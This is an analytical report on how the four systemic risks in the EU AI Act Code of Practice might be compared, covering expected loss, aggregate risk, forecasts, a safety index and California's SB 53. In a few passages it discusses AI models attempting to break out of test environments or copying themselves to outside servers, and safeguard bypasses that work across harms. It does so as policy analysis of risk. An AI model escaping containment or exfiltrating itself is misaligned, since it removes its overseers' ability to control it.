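Gasiola and colleagues describe two further approaches. A "severity-first" regulator looks only at harms above a certain size and then asks how likely they are. If the cut-off were €100 billion, it would look at CBRN and ignore cyber offence. A "probability-first" regulator with a cut-off of 1% a year would do the opposite.

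They argue that the AI Act tends to put severity first, because it bans some uses of AI regardless of how likely the harm is. On that view, CBRN would rank first among the four risks. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but they base it on the rules for AI systems, and the Code contains no comparable list of banned models.

Even the ranking by expected loss is sensitive to the provider's assumptions. The €500 billion could, for example, consist of €100 billion in economic damage and 100,000 deaths, which the provider has valued at €4 million each. At €1 million per death, the damage would be €200 billion and the expected loss €0.2 billion, the same as for cyber offence. The ranking would also change if the yearly chance of a CBRN attack were 0.03% instead of 0.1%, and nobody can estimate the probability of such a rare event that precisely.

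Manipulation could rank anywhere in the table. "Moderate" might mean a 5% chance of €1 billion in damage, which would put it last by expected loss, or a 20% chance of €5 billion, which would put it first. The provider may not have had any figures in mind.

This freedom allows what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", where companies choose whichever interpretation suits them. A provider could truthfully stress that a CBRN attack has only a 0.1% chance of happening and that a cyberattack would cost only €2 billion. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. The AI Office could do this by asking for the probability, the severity and, where possible, the expected loss of every risk.

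### What "overall systemic risk" might mean

A provider must also find the "overall systemic risk" acceptable. The phrase occurs three times in the Safety and Security Chapter, always in Measure 4.1 and alongside "each identified systemic risk". If the phrase means that a provider must combine the four risks, the provider will need a way to compare them.

There is little published commentary on the phrase. In its template, METR interprets it as aggregate risk and notes that the Code requires some process for judging this but doesn't prescribe one.

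The nearest parallel in the AI Act is Article 9(5), on high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. It requires that both the "residual risk associated with each hazard" and "the overall residual risk" be acceptable (AI Act Explorer). Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*), so a court is unlikely to rule on those words soon.

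*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022), a commentary on the draft of Article 9, defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context based on society's current values. This definition clarifies "acceptable" more than "overall". Schuett adds that setting thresholds for acceptable risk is still an open problem.

There are at least three ways to read the phrase in the Code, and the choice between them is a matter of interpretation.

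On the simplest reading of the Code, the overall risk is acceptable if each separate risk is. CSET's summary fits this reading, since it describes providers as releasing a model only when all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. Google's framework works in much the same way. But the words "and the overall systemic risk" would then add nothing, and lawyers usually assume that the words of a rule have some purpose.

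Guidance on Article 9 also separates the two judgements. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a question about why the risk from each hazard is acceptable, followed by one about why the system's overall risk is acceptable.

A provider might find each of four 1% risks acceptable but be less comfortable with a combined 4% chance that something goes badly wrong. The combined chance depends on whether the harms tend to occur together.

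| How the four harms are related | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of all four in a year |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur in the same year | 4% | 0% |
| They are independent | 3.9% | 0.000001% |
| They always occur together | 1% | 1% |

If the four harms are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 96.1%, so the chance of at least one is about 3.9%. A provider that doesn't know how the harms are related can still put that chance between 1% and 4%. That range would be enough to show that it meets an overall limit of 5%, but with a limit of 3% it would need to learn more about how the harms are related.

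A low chance of at least one harm can be misleading, though. That chance is lowest when the four harms always occur together, but the chance of all four in the same year is then a million times higher than if they were independent. The harms are probably connected to some extent, because a single technique for getting around a model's safeguards may work for weapons, hacking and manipulation alike.

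These sums also count the four harms as equally bad. A 4% chance of "at least one harm" means little if one is a €2 billion cyberattack and another is a pandemic. Adding expected losses avoids this problem, and works however the harms are related, as long as the damage from one doesn't make another worse. In the earlier example, the expected losses for CBRN and cyber offence add up to €0.7 billion, but a rating of "moderate" can't be added to that figure.

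Makers of medical devices have faced a similar question for years, because ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for such devices, also requires them to judge overall residual risk. According to the standard's official guidance, as quoted by Maven Profserv, this evaluation "cannot be achieved by adding all individual risks numerically".

According to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, manufacturers instead consider the contribution of every remaining risk and weigh the overall risk against the device's benefits. They may use data on similar products and the judgement of experts from several fields, and they must record their method and criteria in the risk management plan.

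Much of this would work for AI models. Weighing benefits would be harder than it is for a pacemaker, because a general-purpose model has thousands of purposes instead of one. Measure 4.1 also doesn't mention benefits.

A provider could instead ask whether the risks make each other worse. The Code's list of risk characteristics includes the ability to trigger other systemic risks, so the drafters considered this possibility.

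Suppose a provider estimates a 5% chance that its model will try to break out of a test environment and a 20% chance that an attempt would succeed. The chance of a breakout is then 1%. If the next model is just as likely to try but is a much better hacker, with a 60% chance of success, the chance of a breakout rises to 3%. The loss-of-control team might miss this change if it looked only at the model's tendencies, and the cyber team might miss it if it considered only criminals using the model. The Hugging Face intrusion combined loss-of-control and cyber risks in much this way.

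The interaction reading fits the text best, with a minimum requirement that every risk passes. It gives the extra words in Measure 4.1 a purpose, and a provider can apply it even when some of its estimates aren't numerical. Adding up the risks is a useful check when the provider has comparable numbers, but the Code can hardly require it while also allowing estimates such as "moderate".

On this reading, a provider's Framework should at least describe which combinations of risks it looks for, who looks for them, and what result would stop a release. Under Recital (i), signatories must read the Code together with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the office could settle the question in a few paragraphs.

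### Whether to leave the risks uncompared

There are good reasons not to put the four risks on one scale. The harms differ in kind, and weighing deaths against a stolen election requires a moral and political judgement that an AI company has no special authority to make. A common scale could also make the estimates seem more precise than they are. The €0.5 billion in the example depends on a probability that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, yet it looks more reliable than "moderate".

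A provider also doesn't need to rank the risks to decide whether to release a model. If the CBRN risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it, whether or not the cyber risk is worse. Keeping the risks separate helps safety, because a company can't argue that an excellent record on cyber offence makes up for a poor one on biological weapons.

A provider may be strict about one risk and lax about another without anyone noticing, including the provider. In the example, the company might reject a cyber risk with an expected loss of €0.2 billion and accept a CBRN risk with an expected loss of €0.5 billion. It may have a good reason, such as greater confidence in the cyber estimate, but the Code does not require it to explain the difference. Gardhouse and colleagues worry more generally that giving providers wide discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. Discretion is especially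 hard to police when nobody can tell whether a company has used it consistently.

Without a comparison, providers also have little basis for setting priorities. Say the company can afford only one new safeguard this year. Better filters would halve the chance of a CBRN attack, reducing the expected loss by €0.25 billion. Better monitoring would cut the chance of a cyberattack by three quarters, reducing the expected loss by €0.15 billion. A third project would bring manipulation down from "moderate" to "low". Choosing one means comparing the risks, whether or not the company writes the comparison down. The AI Office faces the same problem when it assigns its limited number of experts.

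A rough comparison with its assumptions written out would therefore be better than an implicit one. A provider can make such a comparison under the existing rules by estimating all four risks over the same period, defining its severity terms, and giving ranges where it is unsure. It can still require every risk to pass separately, so that it uses the comparison to decide where to spend and never to excuse an unacceptable risk.

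## Attempts to put the four risks on a common scale

The Code has no common unit for its four risks, but regulators, lawmakers and researchers have devised several measures that could serve as one: time, a safety score, a fixed number of deaths or dollars, and expected harm per year. Most suit CBRN and cyber offence best, and none yet works well for harmful manipulation.

### Pooled forecasts

Under Measure 1.1, each signatory estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce discussed going further by having all signatories answer the same questions about the four risks, possibly twice a year, and pool their answers.

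Putting the four risks on a common scale requires new questions, because the existing estimates can't sensibly be combined. Suppose one provider's next cyber tier begins when a model solves half of a set of hacking challenges that take an expert 8 hours, and another's begins when a model solves half of a set that takes 40 hours. The first provider expects to pass its tier in 3 months and the second in 15. The average of nine months would be meaningless because the estimates are for different events. The providers may also agree about the rate of progress. If both think the length of task that models can handle doubles every five months, they expect models to get from 8 hours to 40 in about a year, which accounts for the whole gap between their estimates.

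A question for pooling forecasts therefore has to specify the test, the pass mark, the date and whose models count. An example is whether any provider will release a model before 2028 that solves half of these 40-hour challenges. Once the date has passed, the AI Office can also score the answers. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If such a model appears, a provider that gave it a 60% chance scores 0.16 and one that gave it 20% scores 0.64. After a few rounds, the AI Office would know whose forecasts to trust. Providers could also use these scores when setting their safety margins.

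Forecasts of harm, unlike forecasts of test results, could show which risk is worse. The Taskforce might ask how likely it is that a chemical attack planned with AI kills more than 50 people before 2030, ask the same about a cyberattack, and compare the two probabilities. Deaths are the wrong measure for manipulation, however, and there is no agreed way to establish that a campaign changed an election. Companies may also hesitate to give their regulator a high estimate of the harm from their own products. Anonymous answers would help, but then the AI Office couldn't build up a record for each provider.

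The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on the plan. CADE's summary of the Taskforce's July meeting doesn't mention forecasting.

### A public index with letter grades

The EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, a public website from September 2026, gives AI developers a grade between F- and A+ for each of the four risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. They took 1,188 questions and tasks from 19 public benchmarks, linked each benchmark to specific harms, and linked those harms to the Code's categories. They then tested 18 models from nine developers, including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have not signed the Code. The only Anthropic models they tested were Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the index leaves out the company's strongest models.

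Models may have seen public benchmark questions during training, so answers to the original wording don't count towards the grade. Each model instead gets four altered versions of a question: one reworded, one more casual or more formal, one framed differently, and one in which the model has to reconsider its first answer. It also gets a version set in an invented work situation, with background documents and some pressure to finish the task. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer key, two AI models grade the responses. These AI graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

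Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. Users can choose between an average and a worst-case view. In the worst-case view, a model that refuses four versions of a dangerous request but fully complies with the fifth gets zero for that request. The models' worst-case scores are about 15 to 37 points lower than their average scores. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 49 and 36.

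Anthropic has the best overall worst-case score at 73.5 (B+), followed by OpenAI at 67.5 (B). Google scores 50.9 (C), and Mistral is last at 17.9 (F+). The Chinese developer Z.ai has the same grade in three categories, which makes its results useful for comparing categories.

| Risk | Tests that count | What they mainly measure | Z.ai's worst-case result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2 | Whether the model helps with requests for weapons | 62.8, B- |
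| Cyber offence | 3 | Whether it agrees to help with attacks, and how useful its answers are | 61.1, B- |
| Loss of control | 1 | Which answers it picks to questions about wanting power, resources or survival | 65.0, B- |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | Willingness to write propaganda or persuade for unethical goals, political bias, views on human rights, flattery | 48.1, C |

The three equal grades don't mean that Z.ai's models pose three equal risks. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions about power are only weak evidence of what it would do with access to a company's servers. The grades also don't measure how much damage would follow, so a model that helps with one phishing request in three could get the same score as one that helps with one nerve-agent request in three.

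The grades also depend heavily on how difficult the tests are. Google's B- for CBRN is the average of 97.2 on one test and 24.6 on the other. Google would have an A+ on the first test alone and a D- on the second alone.

Seven of the nine developers do worst on manipulation, but this may have more to do with the tests than with the danger. One test asks the model to name role models from a given country and marks it down for choosing people from autocratic regimes. Another uses statements from a mid-20th-century questionnaire about authoritarian personality. These tests measure the model's political leanings rather than its ability to change anyone's mind. Rewriting the questions also caused problems, as a human checker judged that only 67% of the sampled manipulation rewrites still tested the original harm, compared with 92% for cyber offence.

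The overall scores match a plain average of the four category scores. The single test for loss of control therefore counts as much as all eleven manipulation tests together, although nobody has shown that the four risks deserve equal weight.

Emmerson and colleagues also let users account for a model's general ability. They raise the safety score to one power and 100 minus the ability score to another, then multiply the results. With equal weights, both powers are ½, so a model with a safety score of 80 and an ability score of 60 gets √(80 × 40), or about 57. A weaker model with a safety score of 60 and an ability score of 20 gets √(60 × 80), or about 69, and ranks higher. Including capability makes sense because a weak model can do less damage when it misbehaves. But a measure of general ability doesn't help compare the four risks, because it can't show that a model is better at virology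 than at hacking.

The index is most useful for comparing developers within one category, since they all face the same tests. Emmerson and colleagues present it as a summary of the available evidence, not a complete measure of systemic risk. Readers could easily miss that distinction. In a survey of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

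### A fixed amount of harm

Unlike the Code, California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the law defines catastrophic risk by whether a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act and OpenAI's general definition of systemic risk use the same figures.

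The law has the advantage of defining "catastrophic" the same way for a chemical attack as for a cyberattack. It also roughly equates deaths with money by treating 50 casualties like $1 billion, or $20 million each. But it doesn't add the two together. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property falls below both limits, although the total would be $1.7 billion at $20 million per death.

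Harmful manipulation fits this definition worst. A campaign that deceives voters and changes an election result may gravely damage a democracy without killing anyone or destroying property. It may also consist of millions of separate conversations, which are hard to call a single incident. The definition would cover it only if something else followed, such as a riot with more than 50 casualties.

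SB 53's limits cover part of cyber offence. One attack that disables a power grid could easily exceed them, but a million small frauds of $2,000 each would not, even though they cost $2 billion in total. Loss of control is difficult to assess this way because the harm may come much later. A model that copies itself to an outside server has escaped its developer's control, but whether that is catastrophic under SB 53 depends on what the model could do next.

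The law's figures also set only how severe an outcome must be, so companies still have to decide how likely it may be before they hold back a model. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, not for breaching a limit that applies to everyone. This helps explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can have such different tiers under the same law.

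### Expected harm

Quantitative risk models include the missing probability. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm from a success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs €1 million. The expected harm is €100 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm becomes €144 million, so the AI model has added €44 million.

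Getting from a test score to the 12% is harder. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) noted that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats. The pilot study, described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), addressed this by showing security experts the hardest tasks a model could solve and asking them to estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack.

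*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended this to nine attack scenarios. The researchers collected estimates from human experts and from AI models playing experts, then ran simulations using many random values drawn from the estimated ranges. In the simulations, AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets. But Anterola and colleagues note that human experts validated the estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Cybench, one of the study's two benchmarks, is nearly useless for newer models because they solve about 93% of it.

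Anterola and colleagues estimated that a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime if the company offered it to the public. They started from an estimate that cybercrime would cost about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result is proportional to that starting estimate.

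| Assumption | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Existing cybercrime costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Existing cybercrime costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI prevents half the added harm from simpler attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI prevents all the added harm from simpler attacks | $18.3 billion |

The uncertainty is wider than the range shown in the table, because the researchers chose many of the other inputs themselves and didn't calculate a combined range. Even the lowest figure is more than ten times SB 53's $1 billion limit. But that limit applies to a single incident, while about 73% of the central estimate comes from phishing, common malware and other simple attacks, most of which do little damage individually.

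The researchers also calculated that bringing the added harm below $1 billion a year would require the company to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release. The target is useful even if the exact percentage is wrong, because the AI Office could ask a provider for evidence that its identity checks and monitoring reduce access to roughly that level.

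The proposed cyber threshold is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. It uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, while none of the earlier models in the comparison completed it. Under the proposal, any model that can complete the attack with a fixed amount of computation would need stronger safeguards. This would give companies a common cyber tier, but that tier wouldn't correspond to one for any other risk.

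### Where the numbers run out

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited for an estimate. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and the attacker has to succeed at all of them. If the chances of success at each stage were 50%, 20%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 50%, the attacker would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A chatbot that made the first stage certain, by answering every question about which pathogen to use, would only raise this to twice in 10,000.

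Some stages have several routes, which makes the attacker more likely to succeed than the odds for any single route suggest. For example, if the attacker could get the pathogen in either of two ways, each with an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of getting it would be 36%. Most existing tests cover the early stages, where the attacker mainly needs information. The later stages depend more on laboratory skill and equipment, and there is no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them.

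GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Even with better data, Anterola and colleagues would measure biological attacks in casualties and cyberattacks in dollars, so anyone comparing the two would still have to assign a dollar value to a life.

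For automated AI research, the closest of their three subjects to loss of control, they look for a break in the rate of AI progress rather than using expected harm. Anthropic's threshold is also based on the rate of progress. Progress at twice the usual rate may well be dangerous, but converting it into deaths or dollars requires assuming what the resulting models would do.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), on which Anterola and colleagues base their approach, was meant for all four of the Code's risks. However, one of the method's developers wrote in a discussion of it, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that the team was taking a "very different" and more qualitative approach to loss of control. The evidence seems to support that choice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the risk as "weakly plausible",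 based on systems available up to mid-2025. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, much of which comes from artificial tests. It is explicitly not an estimate of probability, so it gives no basis for entering a figure such as 1% in a risk model.

Manipulation has received even less attention from people who build these models. Anterola and colleagues leave it out, and so does *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The 2026 paper compares the scenario method with Bayesian networks, which map how each event changes the probability of others. Researchers can update these networks after new tests or incidents. The Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art.

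A single figure for expected harm can also hide how large the possible loss is. A 1% chance of €1 billion in damage and a one-in-100,000 chance of €1 trillion both give an expected harm of €10 million, but society could absorb the first loss far more easily than the second. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk, because extreme but improbable harms can look minor. One remedy is to report expected harm together with the probability that damage will exceed each of several fixed levels, such as €1 billion, €10 billion and €100 billion.

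The AI Office has commissioned work that could make the four risks easier to compare. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI will hold workshops with the office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds for CBRN. It will also help test for manipulation under a separate part of the same tender. Splitting the work by risk lets specialists do each part, but they could easily end up with thresholds that don't match. The AI Office could make a mismatch less likely by giving all the contractors the same time period and the same severity levels for deaths and financial losses. For manipulation, it would also need severity levels based on something else, such as the number of voters a campaign deceives.
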